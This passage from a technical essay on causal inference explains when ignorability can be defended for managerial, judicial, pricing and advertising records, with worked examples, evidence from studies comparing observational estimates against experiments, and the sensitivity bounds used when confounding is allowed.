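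Bertsimas and Kallus argue that ignorability is particularly defensible for records of managerial decisions. Managers, like any policy that might replace them, had to base their decisions on quantities they could observe. If the organisation recorded those quantities in X, X contains everything that could have influenced the decision and is related to the potential outcomes. Bertsimas and Kallus contrast this with studies in which people select their own treatment for reasons the researcher cannot see. They add that ignorability holds trivially if managers chose at random in order to explore.

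This argument is useful because an organisation can investigate it by asking managers what they looked at and checking whether the files contain it. But managers can observe far more than a database usually holds. An account manager may know from a friend that a client is about to merge with a competitor. A customer may threaten to leave during a telephone call and receive a discount on the spot, and the file may show only the risk group and the discount. Even a recorded risk score can be the wrong one if the system has since overwritten the score that the manager saw.

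Bertsimas and Kallus require these quantities to be recorded, and this condition is the part of the argument that most needs checking. The claim about what managers observed can also fail when customers share in the decision. If "discount" in the records means that the customer accepted an offer, the action depends on what customers knew about their own plans, which no manager saw. The firm can avoid this problem by defining the action as the offer, which the manager chose.

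### Why similar units received different actions

Even when the argument succeeds, the firm may have nothing to compare. If two high-risk customers are identical in every recorded respect but only one received a discount, the firm has to explain why the managers treated them differently.

The action is A = g(X, S), where S is everything besides X that influenced the decision. If S never made a difference, everyone with the same X received the same action. Ignorability then holds automatically, because a constant is independent of everything, but overlap fails, because every propensity is 0 or 1. If S did make a difference, ignorability holds when S is unrelated to the potential outcomes among customers with the same X, and generally fails otherwise.

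*Generative Learner for Distributional Causal Effects* (2025) sets out this condition in a standard model of selection, in which a unit receives the action if some function of X exceeds a random shock. The shock must be unrelated to the unobserved determinants of the outcome. This may fail if, for example, units take the action because they expect gains that X does not capture.

At the invented firm, the credibility of the comparison depends on why 100 high-risk customers received no discount. If managers reviewed accounts in alphabetical order and the month's budget ran out at the letter T, the comparison is credible, because surnames probably have little to do with loyalty. If managers telephoned everyone and gave up on the customers who sounded determined to leave, the 100 would have had a low stay rate with or without a discount, and their rate of 0.30 would understate how many of the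 other 400 would have stayed without one. If managers were too busy to reach those 100, that would be harmless in an ordinary month, but not if a service failure had both kept the managers busy and driven customers away.

*Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (Breunig, 2026) studies how much hidden selection an assumption weaker than ignorability would allow. In its example of a training programme, each person has a hidden rank among people with the same X, based on the wage they would earn after training. The assumption allows this rank to influence who takes part, but knowing X must not make the rank more informative about participation. Breunig proves that, for a yes-or-no action, participation can then depend on the rank or on X, but not on both. So if participation rates differ at all between values of X, participation does not depend on the rank, and ignorability holds for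 that potential outcome.

The weaker assumption is no easier to defend at the firm. Breunig shows that it holds exactly when the hidden rank has the same distribution at every X within each group, those who received the action and those who did not. Managers who combine recorded risk with private impressions would violate this condition. They would need a stronger private reason to give a discount to a low-risk customer than to a high-risk one, so discounted low-risk customers would differ from discounted high-risk customers in ways the files do not show.

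### Imbens's three arguments

Economists object to ignorability in general, arguing that people who pursue a goal choose actions for the sake of the outcome, so their choices cannot be independent of the potential outcomes. In his 2004 review, Imbens calls this view unduly narrow and gives three arguments for considering the assumption anyway.

One argument is that an evaluation naturally starts by comparing the average outcomes of treated and untreated units and then adjusts for differences in background. The result may not be final, but a serious study could hardly leave it out. Another is that almost every evaluation has to compare some treated units with some untreated ones, so the researcher must choose which ones to compare. Economic theory can help identify the variables that need adjustment, and whether the researcher has observed them all is an empirical matter. Both arguments are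 good reasons to make the adjusted comparison and to debate whether particular variables are missing, but they don't show that none are.

The remaining argument is that two decision makers with the same recorded characteristics can both choose optimally and still choose differently, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. In Imbens's example, firms decide whether to adopt a new technology. Output is Y = g(A, ε), where ε covers influences such as weather that a firm can't control or foresee. Profit is Y − cA, where c is the firm's own cost of adoption. A firm adopts if the expected gain in output is at least c. If costs vary between firms independently of ε, then adoption is independent of potential output, and ignorability holds for output.

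Suppose the firms are farms whose output would average $100,000 under the old technology and $110,000 under the new one. Adoption costs half of them $4,000 and the other half $16,000, and only the farms with the lower cost adopt. Adopters produce $10,000 more on average than the others, which is the true average effect of adoption on output across all farms.

Imbens warns that the same data need not identify the effect on profit, because profit under adoption depends on c, and c determined who adopted. In the example, adopters make an average profit of $106,000 and the others $100,000, so adoption appears to add $6,000. If every farm adopted, the average gain would be $10,000 in output minus $10,000 in cost, which is zero. If the profit comparison led to a policy of universal adoption, each farm that had not already adopted would lose $6,000.

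Imbens says it may matter for this argument whether the decision maker's objective differs from the outcome the analyst studies. In policy learning the two are often the same. Managers gave discounts to keep customers, and the firm now judges the discounts by whether customers stayed. The variation then has to come from something else, such as differences in budgets or workloads, or the decision makers' mistakes. In the 2014 paper, Imbens points out that people who try to choose well with incomplete information make errors, which may make their choices look as good as random among similar people. These errors help only if they are unrelated to the potential outcomes, and a manager who misreads a customer's mood is still responding partly to that mood.

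### Randomising algorithms and written rules

*Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes the way treatments are assigned to units as critical to any causal analysis. The simplest case is a randomised experiment, where the researcher knows how they were assigned. An algorithm that draws actions at random and logs the probabilities, like the one at *The Boston Globe*, comes close to this. Two subscribers with the same X received different prices because of a random number unrelated to their loyalty.

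The log must contain the probability the algorithm used at the time of each decision, but it need not contain every input to the algorithm. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved, and Imbens restates, that if ignorability holds given X, it also holds given the propensity alone. A firm that has deleted the detailed browsing histories behind its old algorithm can therefore still estimate the value of a new policy, provided it kept the probabilities and the characteristics the new policy will use. This result covers only the action the algorithm drew. If call-centre staff skip customers who seem annoyed, who receives the offer also depends on a human judgement that the log doesn't contain.

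When decisions follow a written rule and its inputs are recorded, ignorability holds, but people with the same inputs all get the same decision. For example, a lender that approves every applicant with a score above 650 and rejects everyone else never approves one applicant and rejects another with the same score. Learning from such records requires other methods. If a loan officer makes exceptions, the lender's files contain both approved and rejected applicants with the same score, but any comparison between them depends on why the officer made the exceptions.

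Organisations can also mistake a rule for the decisions people made after consulting it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment in which judges received recommendations from a fixed formula. The formula combined three risk scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. The judges could disagree, and when they did, the recommendation tended to be harsher than their decision. An analyst who has the formula and all its inputs knows how it produced each recommendation, but not how the judge reached a decision.

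### Bail judges and selective labels

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant would return to court if released. Past records show this only for defendants who were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail to describe this situation, in which decision makers' choices determine which outcomes are observed. In potential-outcome terms, Y(release) is missing for everyone the judge did not release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls the problem pervasive beyond criminal justice. For instance, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it granted.

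A model trained on the released defendants estimates the chance of a missed court date given X and release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes this from the chance given X alone, which is needed for a new release policy. In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge learns at the hearing that 60 of them have steady jobs and families nearby. Those 60 would miss court at a rate of 10 per cent if released, and the other 40 at a rate of 50 per cent. The judge releases 50 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. Ten of those released miss court, five from each group, which is a rate of 17 per cent. If a policy released all 100, 26 would miss court.

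There is direct evidence that judges use information missing from the data. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions made in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. For each of 21 magistrates, they computed every small decision tree that matched the magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. About 18 per cent of decisions contradicted all of that magistrate's trees, and the share ranged from 2 to 33 per cent across magistrates.

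The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions. All of them were explained by errors on the form, events outside the county that the data did not cover, or details that only the magistrate had. The magistrate released one defendant after he explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two family-assault cases of the same legal class, the magistrate released one defendant but not the other because the assaults differed in how violent they were.

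Custody elsewhere is plausibly relevant to whether someone will miss court again, so it could influence both the decision and the outcome. Manchanda and colleagues did not study later outcomes, so their results don't show how large the bias would be. Magistrates may also have used unrecorded facts in the other 82 per cent of decisions, since a tree can match a decision that a magistrate made for another reason.

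According to *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), judges are likely to use unrecorded information, and outcome models that ignore it may be badly biased. Its method adds an unobserved factor that affects both the judge's decision and whether the defendant returns to court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible results when judges may see more than the algorithm does. To obtain a single value, it assumes strict overlap and that, given the recorded data, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been.

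Agreement among experienced judges can also leave outcomes unobserved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that when experts reliably make the same decision in certain cases, those cases have almost no chance of an observed outcome. Some defendants, for example, may not be eligible for bail. An analyst may therefore find that overlap fails where judges agree and that unrecorded information mattered in the cases where they differ.

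Differences between judges can help solve this problem. Manchanda and colleagues found that similar cases received the same ruling about 76 per cent of the time from the same magistrate, but only about 55 per cent of the time from different ones. If a court assigns magistrates by rota, without regard to the defendants, then similar defendants received different decisions partly because of who was on duty. An analyst can use the rota as an instrument, like the randomly timed reminders to managers in the earlier example.

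*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. Better judges make this problem worse, because the more relevant information they pick up at the hearing, the more the defendants they release differ from detained defendants with the same file.

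### People who choose for themselves

Ignorability is hardest to defend when the person affected makes the choice. Imbens illustrates this with A. D. Roy's 1951 model, in which people choose between hunting and fishing, and each person picks the one in which they would catch more. If two people with the same recorded characteristics choose differently, their potential outcomes must differ, because those outcomes determined their choices.

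For example, suppose half the population would catch 10 units a day hunting and 2 fishing, while the other half would catch 8 hunting and 12 fishing. If everyone hunted, the average catch would be 9, and if everyone fished, it would be 7. But when each person chooses the activity that gives them the larger catch, the hunters average 10 and the fishers 12, so fishing looks better by 2 units. Knowing that people choose this way does narrow the possibilities, because each person's unseen catch can't exceed the one they achieved. If no catch can be negative, the average advantage of fishing lies between −5 and 6 units, so even its sign remains unknown.

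Imbens considers the pure version of this model implausible, because people don't know exactly what they would earn and also care about other things, such as the costs of each occupation. The concern remains for choices like going to university or joining a training programme, where people who expect larger gains are more likely to take part. It also applies to customers who ask for a discount, because they know whether they have a better offer from a competitor and the firm usually does not.

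### Prices that follow expected demand

Sellers raise prices when they expect to sell a lot, so the action depends directly on a forecast of the outcome. Imbens examines 111 days of whiting sales by one dealer at New York's Fulton fish market in 1991 and 1992. A regression of the logarithm of quantity on the logarithm of price gives a slope of −0.54. Taken at face value, this means a 10 per cent tax would reduce sales by 5.4 per cent. Imbens argues that an economist would reject this reading because days with a price of $1.10 probably differed from days with a price of $1.00. The higher-priced days may have had more buyers or less fish.

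If more buyers came on expensive days, their demand would hide part of the effect of price. A smaller catch would raise the price without changing what buyers want. Storms at sea reduce the catch, so the weather partly separates these two causes of high prices. On stormy days, the average log price was 0.33 higher than on other days and the average log quantity was 0.36 lower. Dividing the difference in quantity by the difference in price gives −1.09, about twice the regression slope. This ratio measures buyers' response to price only if storms do not change how much fish buyers want.

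Airlines set prices with software that forecasts demand. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for pricing seat upgrades, makes an argument similar to Bertsimas and Kallus's. It argues that recorded information, such as booking time, fare class and demand signals, often drives prices in such settings, which supports ignorability. It also reports that airlines often charge more where they anticipate higher demand, so a naive model may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Both statements can hold only if X contains the signals that the airline used to anticipate demand. If an analyst raised prices on a route after hearing about a local festival, and nobody recorded the festival, adjusting for X would not remove the confounding.

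The team used about 43 million transactions and adjusted for many characteristics of the booking, the flight and the passenger. In markets where prices had varied little, the fitted demand curves still sometimes rose with price, and the team corrected them with limits based partly on analysts' judgement. Either hidden demand or noise could produce such curves, and we can't distinguish the two using the records. In a 17-week trial, upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9 per cent higher than in a weighted combination of comparison markets. This is good evidence that the new prices were better than the old ones in those markets, but much weaker evidence for ignorability, because new prices can be better than old ones even if they are based on biased demand curves.

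## Evidence on how confounding distorts estimates and decisions

Records cannot test ignorability directly, however many there are, because they never show how the discounted customers would have fared at full price. Analysts therefore rely on indirect checks and on studies that compare adjusted estimates with experimental results.

### Indirect checks

A placebo test replaces the outcome with something the action cannot have affected, usually an earlier value of the same outcome. For example, the firm could compare last year's spending among high-risk customers. If those who later received a discount had spent $400 on average and the others $300, the two groups differed before any manager made an offer.

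Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, give two possible explanations for a failed test. Last year's spending may itself be the missing confounder, in which case the firm can add it to X. Or it may reflect something nobody recorded, such as loyalty, and then adding it may not be enough. A passed test is reassuring only if the hidden confounder would have affected last year's spending, which a complaint made last week, for example, could not have done.

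Another check compares two groups that did not receive the action, for different reasons. Suppose 100 high-risk customers got no discount, 50 because the budget ran out and 50 because their manager was away. If ignorability holds for both groups, their stay rates should match, apart from noise. If 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other stayed, at least one of these rates is probably a poor estimate of how many discounted customers would have stayed without the discount. Matching rates would not prove that either estimate is right, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

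A small experiment is more direct. If the firm withheld the discount from 100 randomly chosen high-risk customers, their stay rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell the firm's two worlds apart, but not to detect a bias of 5 points.

### Job training

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used an experiment to test the methods economists used when they had no experiment. The National Supported Work programme had offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and its operators had randomly assigned about half of the evaluation's participants to a control group. LaLonde's male sample had 297 trained men and 425 controls. The programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

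LaLonde then set the experimental controls aside and compared the trained participants with people from two national surveys. As Imbens and Xu recount, the regressions often gave large negative effects, and the estimates varied widely with the choice of model. Measures of model fit were little help in choosing between them. An official with only these estimates could easily have closed a programme that worked.

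Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods on a widely used subset of the data, which has 185 trained men and two years of earlier earnings. The experimental effect in this subset is $1,794. A raw comparison with men in the larger survey gives −$8,497, but the adjusted estimates were all positive, and several were close to the experimental effect.

Results with the other survey were less encouraging, with adjusted estimates ranging from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu kept only men with close counterparts in the other group, the methods agreed better with one another, but all their estimates were negative, whereas the experimental effect for the remaining men was $306. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference, but methods that adjust for the same characteristics can agree with one another and all be wrong.

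The placebo tests cast doubt even on the successful comparison. The programme began after 1975, so training could not have changed earnings in that year, and the experimental data show almost no effect on them. But with either survey, every method found a large negative effect. Imbens and Xu warn that the good match with the larger survey may have given researchers false confidence, and they call that combination of samples an apparent outlier.

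Effects for particular kinds of people, which a targeting policy needs, were even harder to estimate. With the larger survey, the average effect was about right, but the estimated conditional effects ran from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. More than a quarter of the trained men had a negative estimate, so an agency that used these estimates to decide whom to train would have turned them away. Restricting the sample to comparable men brought the two sets of estimates closer together.

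LaLonde's test is harder than the one most organisations face, because his comparison group came from a different source. Men in the surveys had earned an average of about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for men in the experiment, and few of them would have wanted the training.

### Drug trials and insurance claims

Patients who start one of two drugs for the same condition are usually more alike. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers selected patients from the claims who met its entry criteria and matched those on the two treatments, seeking balance on more than 100 pre-treatment characteristics. They registered every protocol before comparing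 outcomes. They chose trials that seemed feasible to imitate, so the results show what claims data can do under favourable conditions.

The correlation between the trial and claims results was 0.82, and in 75 per cent of pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers devised this division after the fact, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

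Adjustment often removed most of the bias. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87, a 13 per cent lower rate on the drug. The unadjusted comparison in claims data gave 0.57, and matching moved it to 0.82.

Insurance claims reproduced the results of three placebo-controlled trials of other diabetes drugs less well. Claims contain no patients on a placebo, so the researchers substituted patients who had started a much cheaper, established class of drug. They expected the two groups to differ in wealth and social circumstances, which claims record poorly. The trials found hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, meaning no clear effect on the heart. The claims gave 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, so an insurer relying on them would have paid for a benefit that the trials did not find.

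Some disagreements had causes other than confounding. In IMPACT, a trial of treatment for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, while the claims data gave 1.13, which would favour the opposite choice. Trial participants had to stop their usual maintenance treatment at randomisation, which ordinary patients do not do, so the two studies answered partly different questions. *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials and their non-randomized emulations*, a reanalysis of 29 of the pairs, traced much of the disagreement to stopping maintenance treatment at randomisation, starting treatment in hospital (which claims data do not record), and drugs whose effects took time to appear.

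The project also checked 35 control outcomes for which earlier research suggested a known result, and 83 per cent came out as expected. Yet six of the claims studies differed significantly from their trials, and five of them had passed this check. Control outcomes cannot show whether the trial and the claims study compared different treatments, and they can also miss confounding. For the diabetes drug with the ratio of 0.81, the control outcome was severe low blood sugar, which the researchers expected the drug to reduce. The estimated reduction was 63 per cent, and an effect that large could easily hide a moderate bias.

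A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has since found a similar pattern in 106 pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between observational estimates and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the observational study imitated the trial's design most closely. On average, the observational estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trial results, even without the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and about 40 per cent of the estimates differed from the trial result by 20 per cent or more.

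Wang and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed imitated trials that had already been published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Some researchers may therefore have adjusted their methods until they got the known answer, or left failures unpublished. RCT-DUPLICATE avoided this problem for two trials by predicting their results while they were still running, and both trials later agreed with the predictions. Overall, the evidence gives reasonable support for using claims to choose between two active drugs when the claims record the outcome well, but much weaker support for using them to decide whether to give a new drug at all.

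### Advertising

Advertising platforms choose who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether adjustment can correct for this selection, using 663 Facebook experiments with a median size of about 7.3 million users. In every experiment, Facebook withheld the advertisement from a random control group. The researchers ignored that group, as if there had been no experiment, and compared users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics.

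They used propensity matching and a machine-learning version of the doubly robust method. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the response rate among people who saw it.

| Response | Experiment | Doubly robust | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
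| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose an advertiser runs a typical campaign, which must raise purchases by 10 per cent to cover its cost. The experiment shows that the campaign loses money, but both adjusted estimates suggest that it is profitable.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show a user an advertisement, and the winner depends on the bids and on predictions made at that moment. Platforms do not usually keep a full record of these auctions. Even 5,000 characteristics do not make ignorability credible if they leave out the ones that determined who saw the advertisement. The methods' estimates were closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

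### Prices based on confounded demand

A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision, because a firm needs to know only whether an effect is positive or negative after costs. Confounding does harm only if it changes that sign or makes the firm rank a worse action above a better one.

The effect of confounding on a pricing decision depends on how far it moves the peak of the profit curve. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) considers a seller who knows only past prices and sales. The seller predicts demand at each price from average sales on the days when that price applied, then picks the price with the highest predicted profit. This prediction can differ from what average sales would be if the seller charged that price every day.

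Suppose true average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose also that the prediction is never wrong by more than a fraction δ of the market, where the market is the highest average demand at any permitted price. The seller then earns at least this share of the best possible profit:

1 − 4δ − 4δ^(3/2) − δ² = 1 − (2√δ + δ)²

The derivation of the bound uses units in which the product costs nothing and demand at price p is 1 − p. The best price is 1/2, which earns a profit of 1/4. In the worst case, the seller overestimates demand by δ at some bad price p and underestimates it by δ near the best price. Prices near the best one then appear to earn at most (1 − δ)²/4, so the seller chooses p if its apparent profit, p(1 − p + δ), is at least that much. The highest such price is (1 + √δ)²/2, and the bound is the true profit at that price divided by 1/4.

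With an error of 1 per cent of the market, the seller is guaranteed about 96 per cent of the best profit. The guarantee falls to 75 per cent with an error of 5 per cent, and to zero with an error of about 17 per cent.

A seller rarely knows δ, but another of the paper's bounds does not require it. It holds if the seller tended to charge less when hidden demand was high, for instance by advertising and discounting at the same time, and if prices and hidden demand are jointly normal. Customers then look more sensitive to price than they are, so the seller charges too little, but in the units above the chosen price is never below half the average past price. However strong the confounding, the seller earns at least 1 − (average past demand / market)² of the best profit. If average past demand was a quarter of the market, this minimum is about 94 per cent.

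This argument fails if sellers charge more when demand is high, as airlines often do. Bertsimas and Kallus simulate a case in which past prices rose with a hidden demand factor, and true demand also follows a curve instead of a straight line. The best price is 2.50, which earns 31.25, while a seller who relies on predicted demand charges 4.33 and earns nothing.

They also used real interest rate data from an online car lender, divided into 16 segments by credit score, loan length and season. Within each segment, one approach used only the rate to predict whether customers would accept a loan, then chose the rate with the highest predicted profit. The chosen rates were significantly worse than the best in 13 segments with a flexible model and in 9 with a simple logistic model. A method that also adjusted for details such as exact credit score and loan size did significantly worse than the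 best in only 2 segments. It recovered 70 per cent of the profit lost by the flexible model and 36 per cent of that lost by the logistic model.

The abstract of the published version of *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational Data-Driven Optimization* describes predictive approaches as generally powerful in practice, with some limitations. That is generous, since the better of the two models, the logistic model, failed the test in 9 of 16 segments. Its rates were not necessarily optimal in the other 7, because the test can miss a real loss when there are few loans. The test also assumes ignorability given the lender's full records, so if the lender set rates using something it did not record, even the benchmark is wrong.

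### Large confounded records or a small experiment

Often the practical alternative to confounded records is a small experiment, which has no confounding but gives noisy estimates. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, work out when the records lead to fewer mistakes. For people with a given X, let m be the distance between the true average effect and the threshold at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let b be how far confounding moves the estimate towards the threshold or past it, and let r be the standard error of the observational estimate divided by that of the experimental one. If both estimates are roughly normal and the experimental one is unbiased, the records are better when:

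b/m < 1 − r

A decision is wrong when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The experimental estimate is centred at a distance m from the threshold and the observational estimate at a distance m − b, so the source with the larger distance relative to its standard error is less likely to lead to a wrong decision.

Suppose a discount is worthwhile if it raises the stay rate by at least 2 points, and its true effect is 6 points. An estimate from a small experiment has a standard error of 5 points, so it leads to the wrong decision about 21 per cent of the time. An estimate from the firm's records has a standard error of 1 point but understates the effect by 2 points on average, so it leads to the wrong decision only about 2 per cent of the time. If the records understated the effect by 5 points, they would usually lead to the wrong decision, and more records would make the mistake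 almost certain. The same is true in the second world, where confounding reverses the sign of the effect.

Fernández-Loría and Provost compared models trained on observational data with models trained on experimental data, using 7,700 simulated data sets. The observational models, each trained on 4,000 people, often did at least as well as the experimental models when the experiment was small and the confounding moderate. When the experiment also had 4,000 people and confounding entirely cancelled the average effect, the observational models did at least as well in only 1.2 per cent of data sets.

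The simulations also accounted for the benefit lost by treating people at random during an experiment. This comparison covered cases where the experiment improved later decisions and the observational model did better than random treatment. With a bias of half the average effect in either direction, the median experiment made up for the loss only if about 30 times as many people as it had enrolled remained to be treated afterwards. For an experiment with 4,000 people, that is about 120,000 later decisions.

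These simulations are favourable to observational data in one respect. They create confounding by adding the same amount to the outcome of every treated person in a data set, which shifts all the estimated effects equally and leaves their order unchanged. Confounding at a real firm may affect only some customers, as in the second world, where it raises the apparent effect only for high-risk customers.

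The paper also gives conditions under which confounded estimates correctly rank people by effect, which is enough if a firm has a fixed budget and wants to treat those who would gain most. In its model, each person has a partly hidden inclination to receive the action, and this inclination is linearly related to both the outcome without the action and the effect. Recorded characteristics that predict a stronger inclination must not change the effect in the opposite direction by another route. The ranking is then correct if people with a stronger inclination have larger effects and better outcomes without the action, and everyone's propensity is above one half. It is also correct if they have larger effects but worse outcomes without the action, and everyone's propensity is below one half.

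The cut-off is one half because the hidden difference between treated and untreated people grows as the propensity moves away from one half in either direction. When all propensities are above one half, this difference biases the effect estimates more for people with higher propensities. If those people also have larger effects, the bias widens the gaps between the estimates but keeps them in the same order. The invented firm does not meet the condition, because its propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 lie on opposite sides of one half.

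The firm can check the propensities, but it cannot observe how the hidden inclination relates to outcomes. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest using the recorded characteristics as a guide to the direction of the hidden ones. They present this only as a way to reject unsuitable models, because a model that passes may still rank people wrongly.

Researchers tested their approach on data from an advertising experiment with nearly 14 million users. To create confounding, they removed some treated users who were unlikely to visit the advertised website and some untreated users who were likely to, then deleted the characteristic they had used to choose whom to remove. This raised the raw estimate of the advertisement's effect on visits from 1.03 to 4.08 percentage points. Even after adjustment, a model trained on about 6.3 million of these confounded records overestimated the average effect. Yet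 it generally chose better targets than a model trained on 50,000 users from the original experiment, except when the advertiser could target only a small fraction of people.

The estimated propensities in this case were all between 82 and 100 per cent, which met the paper's condition. Even if the ranking is correct, the advertiser cannot use the estimates to decide where to stop, because they are inflated and make the advertisement look worthwhile for too many people. A small experiment can help with both problems. The advertiser can rank users with the confounded model, then use the randomised users to measure how many extra visits come from targeting the top 10 per cent, the top 20 per cent and so on.

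## Choosing a policy when some confounding is allowed

If ignorability is in doubt, the firm can still use its records. It can work out which effects are compatible with them, narrow that range with an assumption weaker than ignorability, and look for a policy that does acceptably well across the remaining effects.

### Bounds without ignorability

Without ignorability, the firm can bound the stay rates of its 500 high-risk customers the same way it bounded the values of whole policies. With a discount, 200 stayed and 100 outcomes are missing, so the group's stay rate is between 200/500 = 0.40 and 300/500 = 0.60. Without a discount, 30 stayed and 400 outcomes are missing, so the rate is between 30/500 = 0.06 and 430/500 = 0.86. The effect of the discount is therefore between 0.40 − 0.86 = −0.46 and 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54.

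*Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) calls the lower limit on each outcome the natural bound and credits it to Charles Manski (1990). For a yes-or-no outcome and two actions, the interval for the effect always has a width of 1. It therefore always includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show that an action helps.

They can't show that a new policy beats the managers either. The natural bound counts only the recorded successes in which the managers did what the policy would have done. For "discount the high-risk customers only", that is 200 + 360 = 560 customers in 1,000, fewer than the 670 the managers kept.

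### A limit on hidden influence

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, is a compromise between ignorability and no assumption at all. Let U stand for the unrecorded factors that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and let e(a | x, u) be the propensity given both X and U. The model limits how far U can move the odds of an action, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

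1/Λ ≤ [ e(a | x, u) / (1 − e(a | x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(a | x) / (1 − e(a | x)) ] ≤ Λ

A high-risk customer's odds of a discount are 0.8/0.2 = 4. With Λ = 2, what the managers privately knew about a customer could at most halve or double those odds, to 2 or 8, so the chance of a discount stays between 67 and 89 per cent. Λ = 1 gives ignorability, and an infinite Λ gives the bounds given earlier.

By Bayes' rule, this limit on decisions becomes a limit on outcomes. Any given outcome can be at most Λ times as common, and at least 1/Λ times as common, among people who did not receive an action as among those who did. The 100 high-risk customers without a discount would therefore have stayed with one at a rate of at least 0.50/Λ. The 400 with a discount would have stayed without one at a rate of at most 0.30Λ. For the whole group, this gives:

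With the discount, at least: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50/Λ = 0.40 + 0.10/Λ

Without the discount, at most: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.30Λ = 0.06 + 0.24Λ

Above Λ = 7/3, the second rate has a tighter upper bound, 0.86 − 0.56/Λ, because of the limit on how rare leaving can be. The worst-case effect is the difference between the two lines. It reaches zero when 0.24Λ² − 0.34Λ − 0.10 = 0. The positive solution is Λ = 5/3, where both rates equal 0.46.

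| Λ | Stay rate with discount | Stay rate without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| 5/3 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.20 to 0.46 | 0 to 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.18 to 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.06 to 0.86 | −0.46 to 0.54 |

We can reach 5/3 more directly by supposing that the discount changed nobody's mind, so the 230 high-risk customers who stayed would have stayed anyway. The managers gave a discount to 200 of them and not to the other 30, so their odds of getting one were 6.67, compared with 4 for the high-risk group as a whole. The ratio of these odds, 5/3, is the least hidden selection that could account for the entire gain. The second world, where the discount does harm, requires Λ = 2.

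The 10-point loss among low-risk customers is half as large as the gain among high-risk ones, but it takes more confounding to explain. Of the 60 low-risk customers who left, 20 had received the discount and 40 had not, so their odds of receiving it were 1 to 2, twice the group's odds of 1 to 4. If the discount had no effect on low-risk customers, confounding must account for this difference, which requires Λ = 2.

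### How large Λ might be

Analysts cannot estimate Λ from the records, so they usually use the measured variables as a benchmark. They leave out each variable in turn, see how much the odds of the action change, and ask whether a hidden factor could plausibly matter as much. At the firm, 500 of 1,000 customers received a discount, so the odds of receiving one are 1 for everyone if the risk group is left out, and 4 or 1/4, depending on the group, if it is included. A hidden factor as influential as risk would therefore correspond to Λ = 4, well above the value at which the case for the discount fails.

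This comparison can mislead. Suppose the file contained two nearly identical risk scores. Leaving out either one would barely change the odds, because the other carries almost the same information, so both would look unimportant even though risk drove the decisions. A hidden factor may have no such near-duplicate in the file. Organisations also tend to record what is easy to record, so an unrecorded threat to leave, made over the telephone, need not resemble anything in the file. The comparison can also overstate hidden confounding, since a variable such as the manager's region may shift the odds a great deal but have nothing to do with loyalty.

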